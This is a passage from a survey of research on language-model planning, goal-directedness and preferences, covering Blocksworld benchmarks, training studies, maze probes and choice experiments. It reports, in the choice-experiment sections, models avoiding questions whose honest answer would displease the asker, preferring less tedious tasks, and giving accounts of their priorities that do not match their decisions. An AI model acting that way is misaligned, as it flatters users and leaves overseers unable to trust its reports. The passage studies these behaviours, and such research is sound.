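The best-known problem of this kind is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time and can only move a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose C stands on A, B stands on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first achieves part of the goal but leaves A under both blocks. A solver that looks ahead moves C to the table first, then puts B on C and A on B.

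A model's training data may include many descriptions of people stacking blocks, so a correct answer could come from familiar wording. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the same rules but renames the actions and relations. "Pick up" might become "wug" and "is on top of" might become "zops", so the rule would be that one can wug a thing only if nothing zops it. The change doesn't affect a conventional planning program, because it doesn't use the meanings of the words.

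Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues included both versions in PlanBench, a collection of planning tests for language models. Early models were unreliable on the ordinary version and failed almost completely on the disguised one. Kambhampati and colleagues put their conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, which begins "LLMs can't plan".

That result does not hold for newer models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) tested models on 45 new problems in each of eight domains. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced all names with random strings.

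| Solver | Ordinary names, out of 360 | Disguised names, out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Every model that solved any problems still did worse when the names were disguised. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised puzzle from its structure in four of the domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, but never in the other four. Yet disguising the names reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Remembering a familiar puzzle therefore cannot explain most of its success.

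The length of a plan is a poor measure of how much looking ahead it required. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from scratch. This method works for any number of blocks and never requires choosing between two promising routes, although the model still has to keep track of where the blocks are. The language models did especially well in domains with repetitive actions. In Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 problems, while the conventional planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The conventional planners needed only one processor core and at most half an hour per problem, far less computing than the language models used.

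Results for recent models still vary widely. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, reported that Gemini-3-flash solved 97 per cent of Mystery Blocksworld problems unaided and GPT-5.4 only 33 per cent. Something other than ability, perhaps its settings, seems to have held GPT-5.4 back, because it averaged about 28 per cent on the study's four PlanBench domains while the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77 per cent. The scoring was also less reliable than Corrêa and colleagues', because another language model judged whether each plan matched a reference answer.

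La Malfa and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 translate each problem into a formal description, which a conventional planner solved. The success rate on Mystery Blocksworld rose to 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 could therefore describe the starting position, the rules and the goal accurately enough for a planner to use, although it usually failed to find a plan itself.

### Training a planner from scratch

Companies rarely disclose their models' training data, so these scores cannot show where the ability came from. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on tasks they designed. Each task gives the model a stock of items and names an item to make. In one, the target is a Star Elixir, which requires a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix. A Ruby Matrix requires a Nymph Gel and a Quartz Solution, and a Nymph Gel requires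 two materials already in stock, so the model has to start with those two. The prompt gives the category of each item in stock but no recipes, so the model must have learned the recipes in training.

One group of models learned to name the next action directly. Another learned to write out its reasoning, starting from the target, recalling its recipe, noting what was missing, and working backwards until it reached something it could make immediately. On tasks of up to five steps, the direct group succeeded 89.5 per cent of the time and the reasoning group 98.9 per cent. The gap grew to 39 percentage points on tasks of six to eight steps and to 46 points on longer ones. The direct group had learned its training tasks faster, much as small networks can memorise answers before they learn a rule.

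The researchers wrote this search procedure into the training examples. The result shows that a model can learn to plan from demonstrations and apply the method to new combinations of items, but not that it would invent such a method on its own, as the Sokoban agent did when it learned from rewards alone.

Training on short tasks did not prepare the models for long ones. A model trained only on tasks of up to five steps solved 93 per cent of such tasks at least once in eight attempts, but fewer than 1 per cent of the six-to-eight-step tasks and none of the longer ones. Adding 5 per cent of the available six-to-eight-step examples to the training data raised success at that length to 52 per cent. For the longest tasks, adding 5 per cent of the available examples raised success from zero to 11 per cent, and adding half raised it to 79 per cent. This resembles the finding that networks need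 variety in their training tasks, except that here the tasks had to vary in length.

Success fell sharply when the researchers mixed in bad examples, which picked materials from the stock without working anything out and were usually wrong. Average success across the three task lengths was 79 per cent with good examples only, 26 per cent with equal numbers of good and bad kinds of example, and 15 per cent with twice as many bad kinds as good. With that last mix, the model never completed a long task. A model had at most 20 turns, so a task that needed 15 actions left room for only five wasted ones. Ordinary web text contains many poor decisions, which may be one reason why base models plan badly over long stretches.

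### What later training changed

Men and colleagues then compared two kinds of post-training, reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only for making the target item and distillation in which a teacher model that always succeeds assesses each token the student writes. Both used only the alchemy tasks, although the models had also learned recipes in farming and electronics.

The model that had seen equal numbers of good and bad examples improved from 26 per cent to between 36 and 43 per cent, depending on the method and the length of the training tasks. It also improved in the two other domains. For example, after distillation on short alchemy tasks, its success on six-to-eight-step farming tasks rose from 10 to 33 per cent. The model that had seen only good examples gained almost nothing. Post-training seems to have worked mainly by making the model use its better way of planning more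 often, which agrees with what Nainani and colleagues concluded about code.

Reinforcement learning helped in fewer settings than distillation. Distillation raised average success from 15 to about 34 per cent even with twice as many bad kinds of example as good. Rewards for final results helped only when the training tasks were short, because the model almost never succeeded on longer tasks and so had little to learn from.

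In another experiment the teacher knew different recipes for the same items. It solved every task with its own recipes, but it taught the student badly. Average success on six-to-eight-step tasks changed as follows:

| Student | Alchemy | Farming | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| After a teacher with the same recipes | 42% | 31% | 26% |
| After a teacher with different alchemy recipes | 6% | 27% | 21% |

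The student apparently adopted the teacher's way of planning, which helped in farming and electronics, but the mismatch damaged its knowledge of alchemy. Men and colleagues distinguish planning patterns, roughly a search procedure, from planning knowledge, roughly a map. Training can evidently improve one and damage the other. The target item varied between tasks, so these models learned to plan for a goal they were given, using recipes they knew.

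### Measuring effort against ability

A model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

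GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀).

R is the model's average score on the task, R₀ is the average score from acting at random, and R_c is the best average score the model's capabilities allow. A value of 1 means the model fully used its capabilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one test of goal-directedness (GD), the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about a tenth of the block's height. With four blocks, two picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. Suppose tests of measuring alone show that a model is accurate enough to average 16.8. If its towers average only 16.2, then GD = (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. A less accurate model whose towers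 also average 16.2 scores 1 if that is the best its measuring allows, because GD compares each model's result with what its own abilities make possible.

To estimate R_c, the researchers split each task into parts, tested the model on each part separately, and simulated what it would achieve if it performed each part equally well within the whole task. Besides the tall tower, the tasks included dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building those towers while some actions went wrong and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work. A fourth task combined all these demands.

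Most of the eight models were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead anyway. Longer conversations did not fully explain the gap, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the parts one at a time in a single conversation than when they had to organise the whole task themselves.

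Goal-directedness scores did not depend only on ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building an arrangement specified for them, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its measured abilities would allow.

The method works only if the model understands how the parts fit together, since otherwise a low score could reflect poor planning. The researchers read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right approach, though some needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. All eight models date from early 2025 or earlier. The study left out models that reason at length before acting, because those models often invented the environment's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but the method still applies.

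A model could also score low because it is pursuing a second goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or to finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so whatever holds a model back seems to persist across tasks. It could be a standing preference for finishing early or a habit of moving on after one measurement. The formula cannot distinguish these because it measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

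### Useful and useless keys

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied one model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, in more detail. They gave it mazes between 7 and 15 squares wide, with the whole maze shown as text in the prompt. The model reasoned and then made one move at a time towards a goal square. It chose the best move less often as the mazes grew larger and the walls denser.

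The researchers then changed the mazes without making them harder, by rotating, reflecting and transposing them and by swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. A model that always headed for one corner would have done worse after the swap, so this model was following the goal's position, unlike the CoinRun agent that ran past a moved coin.

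In another set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in all 100 runs. Fetching the key was a means to the goal the model was given, and the prompt explained what keys and doors do.

When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. It made few wrong moves in these mazes, but 75 per cent of them were towards the key. In a third set of mazes, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. An unbiased agent would take each path about half the time, but the model collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same mazes without a key.

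Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of what it has read about games. If so, broad training gave it a tendency that nobody specified for the task and that slightly conflicts with the goal in the prompt. This is far from showing a standing preference, because the tendency appeared in only one type of task. The tendency may also just reflect a mistake, if the model sometimes assumed that a maze with a key must have a door. One could test this by stating in the prompt that the key has no use, or by seeing whether the model also collects keys in tasks unrelated to games.

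### A blurred map and a short plan

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's activations. Before the model began reasoning about a move, a probe could correctly classify about 70 to 75 per cent of the squares as wall, open space, goal or the model's own position. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their actual positions, but it was much less reliable about walls.

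Inaccuracies in the decoded map might explain some of the model's mistakes. The researchers worked out the best moves on that map and found that 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map. They read this as evidence that many errors came from faulty beliefs rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is weak because several of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a wrong move can easily be right in a slightly different maze by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real maze better (about 87 per cent) than the decoded one (about 82 per cent). The model can attend to the maze in its prompt at any time, so it does not have to rely on the internal map that the probe decodes.

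The evidence for plans inside the model is even weaker. A decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It predicted all five of the next moves correctly at most 7.3 per cent of the time. That is far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing, but routes often continue in one direction, so a decoder could beat random guessing by predicting the same move several times. Information about the maze and the more distant moves was easier to decode before reasoning than after it, which may mean that the activations had come to represent mainly the next step.

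Editing the model's activations mostly failed to change its behaviour. The researchers swapped in activations from a maze where the goal or the model was in a different position. This had an effect only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens that describe the maze or those just before the move. Replacing every layer at the maze tokens is close to rewriting the prompt. Bush and colleagues could redirect the Sokoban agent by editing its stored route, but nobody has yet shown the same for this model. Its behaviour when the maze changes is therefore the stronger evidence that it pursues the goal.

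### Who decides what the goal is

Saying that the model "pursues the goal" assumes a particular description of what it is doing. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because each one shows only how well the observer's chosen model fits the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard's main example is a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it would make the same run in each case. Observers can always divide a goal more finely, so no finite set of observations is enough to identify a single description. Measures that compare behaviour with the best possible behaviour also have trouble when behaviour makes no difference to whether the goal is reached. If there is no cheese in the maze, for example, wandering at random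 is as good a way of getting it as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' correction for ability may deal with some such cases.

They also doubt that researchers can read goals from a network's internals, since different networks can pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, so they did not find a common code for the task across separately trained networks. Researchers may still be able to find a goal within a single network, as Mini and colleagues did with their maze network.

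Part of this objection is Armstrong and Mindermann's planner-reward problem again. But many of the rival descriptions lead to different predictions. An experimenter can offer the mouse a different cheese, or feed it first, and see whether it still runs. Each such test rules out some descriptions, even if it never narrows them to exactly one. The difficulty is also smaller when the experimenter supplies the goal, because the test only has to show whether behaviour follows the goal when it changes. It is much greater when a system does something that nobody asked for. The attraction to the useless key could be an attraction to keys, to progress in games, or to any object that the prompt explains.

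Rajcic and Søgaard recommend that researchers keep measuring, state the assumptions behind each measure, and watch how behaviour such as persistence develops in realistic simulations with several agents.

### Starting again after a setback

Persistence matters most for agents that work on long tasks, because they meet more obstacles. It is also central to Soares's claim that completing long tasks already amounts to wanting something. Everitt and colleagues tested persistence by asking models to build a 15-block tower, which collapsed when it reached a certain height. The model could then stop or start again.

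Among the models from OpenAI and Anthropic, those with higher goal-directedness scores were generally more inclined to rebuild. The Gemini models did not fit this pattern, although two of them were among the three that came closest to full goal-directedness. Persistence after a setback may therefore be partly separate from careful work. Counts of repeated actions can also mislead. A model that keeps rebuilding a tower may be pursuing its goal, or it may be stuck in a loop, because a language model that has produced the same output several times can get stuck repeating it.

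Even deliberate rebuilding could come from the goal in the prompt, which asked for a tower, rather than from a standing preference. An agent that works for days and gets around every obstacle could likewise be pursuing a goal it was given.

Experimenters could separate the two explanations by adapting the unpalatable-food test from the animal studies. They would let the tower fall and then tell the model that nobody needs it any more. If the model stops building, it was building because of the instruction. If it carries on, the instruction no longer explains its behaviour, and the experimenters would have to test whether it also builds towers when told to sort the blocks by colour.

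## Choice experiments on the preferences of language models

In the maze experiments, a model went out of its way to collect a useless key, but only in one kind of task. Choice experiments test for such unrequested tendencies much more widely. The experimenter asks a model which outcome it prefers in each of many pairs, then checks whether the answers are consistent. The questions don't give the model a goal, so any consistency comes from its training or from how the experimenter asks.

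### From answers to a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested the preferences of 23 language models over 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact. In each question, the researchers described two outcomes as states of the world, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options, because some models favour one letter. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers used a program to choose the pairs likely to be most informative.

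A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers fitted a utility function that allows for noise. In this Thurstonian model, the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², as if the chooser drew a fresh number for each option and took the larger. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

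where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Φ(0) is 0.5, for example, and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

Suppose a model compares a horse, a kayak and $10, and every variance is one half, so that the square root in the formula is 1. The model picks the horse over the kayak in 17 of 20 answers, which puts the horse's average utility 1.04 above the kayak's. It picks the kayak over the $10 in 14 of 20 answers, which puts the kayak 0.52 above the $10. If the $10 has a utility of 0, the kayak is at 0.52 and the horse at 1.56. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the horse over the $10 about 94 per cent of the time, or 19 times in 20. If it does, these three utilities describe its choices between all three pairs.

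If the model usually takes the $10 over the horse, its preferences form a cycle: horse over kayak, kayak over $10, $10 over horse. Assigning a number to each option cannot reproduce a cycle. A model that chose between each pair by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles in preferences became rarer as models grew more capable, falling below 1 per cent in the largest. The larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. The utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its possible results in larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of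 the time. The researchers concluded that value systems had emerged in these models in a meaningful sense.

The low cycle rate supports that conclusion less than it may seem to. A program that always chose the alphabetically first option would have no cycles, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. The gambles and free answers make such a shallow rule unlikely, but a model could still be reporting which outcomes people generally consider better. Its answers would then form a consistent order because human opinion roughly does. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and suspect that overlapping training text is the cause.

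They also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between goods, by fitting the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N units of each good. If two curves both have slope a = 1 but one is 2.3 higher, then one unit of the higher good is worth about ten of the other, since ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o valued one life in Japan at roughly ten lives in the United States. The model might deny this preference if asked outright. The figure depends on the fitted curves as well as the model's answers, so it is more sensitive to the method than a direct choice would be.

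### Wording, labels and order

In 2025 Ariba Khan and two colleagues criticised survey-style tests of models' cultural values because small changes in presentation changed the results considerably. The same problem could affect any preference inferred from multiple-choice answers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites further studies in which models' choices varied with the order of the options, how the question was asked, the persona the model was told to adopt, and its reasoning settings.

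Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks on this. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and placed the questions after long passages of software engineering work. The fitted utilities stayed strongly correlated across all these versions. But the checks covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and a high correlation is fairly easy to get when the outcomes range from an asteroid impact to a gift of $500,000. Many close choices could change without affecting the correlation much.

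The order of the options matters most in close choices. GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between a car and $3,000, whichever came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and chose the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into an even split, which made the fitted utilities predict choices much better across many models. Their interpretation of the car example is reasonable, but a habit of answering "A" whenever two options are close would produce the same data.

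### Seven steps on a ladder

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a test that focuses on close choices. If a model prefers an outcome to an alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and had the language model Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, which made a seven-step ladder. A ladder about a recession, for instance, could run from the deepest slump at step 1 to the mildest at step 7.

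Another model, GPT-5.5, checked 146 ladders, and 100 passed. A ladder passed only if GPT-5.5 picked the better of two steps at least 95 per cent of the time and put all seven shuffled steps in the right order. A third check looked for steps that changed something besides the intended property. Only 9 ladders passed it completely. The result was inconclusive for 115 others, which the researchers did not exclude for that reason, so some ladders may vary in more than one respect.

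The researchers compared every step with the same 30 statements, asking each question 20 times, half of them with the options swapped. For each ladder and statement, this gives seven win rates, the shares of answers in which the model chose the ladder's outcome. The curve passes if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

A curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 passes. If the fifth rate is 0.48 instead of 0.65, the curve fails, because the model chose an improved outcome less often than the original. Each model produced 3,000 curves. The table covers the six models tested both with and without reasoning before the answer. It shows the share of curves that passed and how often each model picked the better of two steps from the same ladder.

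| Model | Curves passed, no reasoning | Curves passed, reasoning | Better step chosen, no reasoning | Better step chosen, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 97.7% | 94.2% |
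| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 98.6% | 97.5% |

The models almost always recognised the better step when they saw two steps side by side, so confusion about which was better cannot explain most of the failures. Across the 16 combinations of model and setting, an average of 59.5 per cent of curves passed. Reasoning raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model but lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid. GPT-5.4 Nano with reasoning did better than the standard GPT-5.4 model without it.

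The scores did not rise with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger standard model in both settings, and Ministral 3B, a much smaller model, scored 58.2 per cent without reasoning, about the same as standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, may make preferences more coherent. This remains a conjecture because they tested several sizes in only one family.

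The pass mark has a weakness, because a completely flat curve also passes. A model that prefers the comparison statement to all seven steps gets full credit. Such a model may be coherent if, for example, no improvement in a generator could outweigh curing a disease. Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had unusually flat average curves. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend, from 86 to 77 per cent for Nano. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves. But reasoning also made the models' choices on left-out comparisons easier to predict, especially Nano's, which suggests that the choices became more orderly.

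Scores varied by subject too. With reasoning, the models passed 89 per cent of curves about life and species but only 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text. The evidence for this is thin, since there were only four ladders on life and species and three on personal freedom.

### How a model can avoid cycles and still fail ladders

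The two studies test different parts of a model's ranking, so both can be right even though they appear to conflict. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 varied ones usually differ widely in value. If one ladder's seven steps were among the 500, only about one random triple in 7,000 would include two neighbouring steps. A model could therefore get nearly all its close choices wrong and still have very few cycles.

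A curve also has six chances to fail the ladder test, because a single dip in the win rate is enough. If each step had an independent 8 per cent chance of a dip, only about 61 per cent of curves would pass (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61), so an average score of 59.5 per cent is compatible with most steps going in the right direction. Most curves did rise overall, and knowing the step improved predictions of left-out choices for 95 per cent of the ladders.

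A failed curve does not always contain a cycle either. If a model chooses step 4 over a statement 90 per cent of the time and step 5 over it 80 per cent of the time, the curve fails, but the model still usually prefers both steps to the statement. A cycle appears only if the model chooses step 5 over the statement less than half the time, so that it prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to the statement, and the statement to step 5. The pass mark does not distinguish failures that contain a cycle from those that don't.

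Larger models may thus have a broad ranking of outcomes that is stable but unreliable in its fine detail. Such a ranking would be enough for a standing preference between very different outcomes, but a poor basis for calculations that need precise utilities, such as exchange rates between lives. Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent chooser to pass nearly every curve, but they did not test people, so it is unclear how far the models fall short of human consistency.

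### Making models do what they choose

All these answers concern hypothetical outcomes, so nothing happens to the model whichever letter it picks. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the one they chose. Economists use similar designs because people sometimes say they want things they would not choose if the choice were real.

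One experiment had models choose between a shorter version of a task and one with twice as many items, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, or writing 8 or 16 metaphors. Most models favoured the shorter version more when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. If models chose only to minimise effort, they would favour the shorter version equally in tedious and creative tasks that needed the same amount of text.

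In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora, but the researchers composed 20 to prompt the kind of writing that models had produced when allowed to write about anything they liked. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every category of real ones. The gap between the most and least popular categories was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means a model would choose the more popular one about 97 per cent of the time. The models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. This lowered a question's rating by 310 points, giving it about a one-in-seven chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar question.

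Wang and colleagues also offered the models tasks from different occupations. Professional, scientific and technical work was the most popular, and real estate was among the least popular. The models agreed less about occupations than about questions.

These choices determined what the models did next, so they are better evidence than answers about hypothetical kayaks. It is less clear whether doing the work was good or bad for the model in the way that gaining or losing money is for a person. The leisure result is also partly circular. If a model is most likely to write contemplative essays when nobody directs it, it may choose a question that leads to one simply because that continuation is the most probable. Wang and colleagues suggest that reluctance to give unwelcome answers could come from post-training that rewarded pleasing ones. They argue that many of the other preferences have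 no obvious source in training, but they tested no base models, so they could not trace when the preferences appeared.

On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some weaker models often chose by position, which can create cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On the occupational tasks, the correlation nearly disappeared once the biased models were removed. Mazeika and colleagues averaged out position effects and treated them as indifference, whereas Wang and colleagues count the resulting cycles as incoherence. Part of the apparent gain in coherence with capability therefore depends on how researchers treat position bias.

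### What models say they weigh and what their decisions imply

A model's own account of its priorities is another possible source of evidence. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared such accounts with the models' decisions about patients. In each case, a model could diagnose a disease, rule it out, or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked how probable the disease was, then calculated which penalties for the possible outcomes would best explain the decisions.

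Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.5 for deferring. If the disease has a probability of 0.3, deferring is the best choice, because the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing the disease and 1.2 for ruling it out. Diagnosing is best when the probability is above 0.5, and ruling the disease out is best when it is below 0.125. A researcher can infer the ratios of the penalties from the probabilities at which a model switches between actions.

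To allow for inconsistent choices, Yamin and colleagues used the formula

Pr(a) = exp(−L(a)) / Σ exp(−L(a′)),

where L(a) is the expected cost of action a and the sum covers all three actions. With the costs above, the model would defer in 43 per cent of such cases. If every cost were ten times as large, the ratios and the best action would stay the same, but the model would defer in 88 per cent. The ratios therefore describe what the model favours, and the overall scale describes how reliably it acts on it.

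The table shows how often each model made the best decision, judged either by the costs the model reported or by the costs inferred from its decisions. In the last column, the prompt also included the true probability of the disease.

| Model | Reported costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, true probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
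| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The researchers fitted the inferred costs to the decisions, which gave them an advantage over the costs the models reported. In some settings the models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit by setting the cost of deferral near zero. Even so, the reported costs predicted the models' decisions poorly.

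The inferred costs were not stable either. When the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less, as though the cost of deferring had risen. A standing preference about medical errors should not change because the same uncertainty is given as a number. When the researchers told the models which costs to use, the inferred costs usually moved towards the requested ones but often stopped short or went too far, and sometimes moved the wrong way.

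Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested their estimates of models' preferences on decisions not used to make them. The models chose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and ease of keeping to the treatment. From choices on 400 problems, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to each quality. These weights predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems. The models also named the quality that had mattered most, but their answer matched the one with the greatest estimated influence in only about 61 per cent of cases.

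Some of that mismatch may come from error in the estimates, especially when two ratings have nearly equal influence. The models rarely gave absurd reasons. When the researchers replaced durability with the thickness of the label's border, the models named border thickness as decisive in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The choices were clearly systematic, but the prompt told the model to improve patients' outcomes over five years, so the weights describe how a model pursues a goal it was given. They could be stable even if the model had no standing preferences.

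### Separating preferences from mistakes

Fitting a utility function to a model's choices can also make poor planning look like a preference. Suppose a model shares a fishery and takes 10 tonnes this season and nothing next season, when it could have taken 5 this season and 8 next. If it gives next season's catch a weight of δ, the second option is worth 5 + 8δ, so a model that cares only about its own catch would take the 10 for any δ below 0.625. An observer who assumes that it planned perfectly might instead conclude that it wants to deprive others of fish or damage the stock.

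Abels and colleagues estimate preferences and decision errors together. Their utility function covers an agent's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Other parameters describe how the agent turns these preferences into moves. It may discount the future, look only one step ahead on some turns, repeat its last move, choose inconsistently between good moves, or occasionally act without regard to their value. The value of action a in state s is

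Q(s, a) = E[ΔU + δV(s′)],

where E denotes an average over the possible results, ΔU is the immediate change in utility and V(s′) is the value of the best play from the next state. In the last round no future remains, so neither discounting nor short-sightedness can affect the choice. Comparing early and late rounds can thus help to separate impatience from a lack of concern for others.

The researchers tested models in three games that set private gain against shared interests. Players contribute to a common fund in one, try to avert a collective loss in another, and draw on a shared resource in the third. The models also took 15 standard tests of social and environmental preferences. The preferences inferred from those tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to one game kept some predictive value in the others. Estimating both errors and preferences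 gave better predictions than assuming perfect planning.

Some pattern in the models' behaviour therefore carried over between games, and isolated test questions did not detect it. It may not have been a preference of their own, because the researchers had instructed the models to adopt 24 profiles with different priorities. The models broadly followed these instructions, though the inferred weights varied between models and games. The transfer could come from a supplied goal that persisted through several games, or from shared habits of play. The method also has to assume how preferences lead to moves, which behaviour alone cannot establish, according to the planner-reward result.

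### Telling a preference from a habit of answering

A model has a habit of answering if it reliably gives a certain kind of reply to a certain kind of question, regardless of the consequences. Such a habit can be consistent, free of cycles and robust to rewording, so these properties are not enough to establish a standing preference. The important question is whether the model's choice depends on the outcome.

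Wang and colleagues' design could test this with a change like swapping the lamps in the ring of five rooms. If a model regularly chooses writing metaphors over sorting words, the experimenter would tell it that choosing "metaphors" now leads to the sorting task, and choosing "sorting" leads to writing metaphors. A model that chooses "metaphors" out of habit would end up sorting words, while a model that prefers writing metaphors would choose "sorting", provided it understood the new rule. The experimenter could check that understanding separately.

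The experimenter could also test how much extra work the model would do to get the task it prefers. The model might have to convert some temperatures before it could write metaphors, with the number increasing until it chose to sort words instead. If its preference is stable, it should accept any number of conversions below the one at which it switches. Wang and colleagues cite a related attempt by Zhou and Ackerman to use models' preferences as incentives for better work, which had no reliable effect. This is evidence against the idea that the preferences found in choice experiments generally motivate models, although the particular rewards may have been too weak or implausible.

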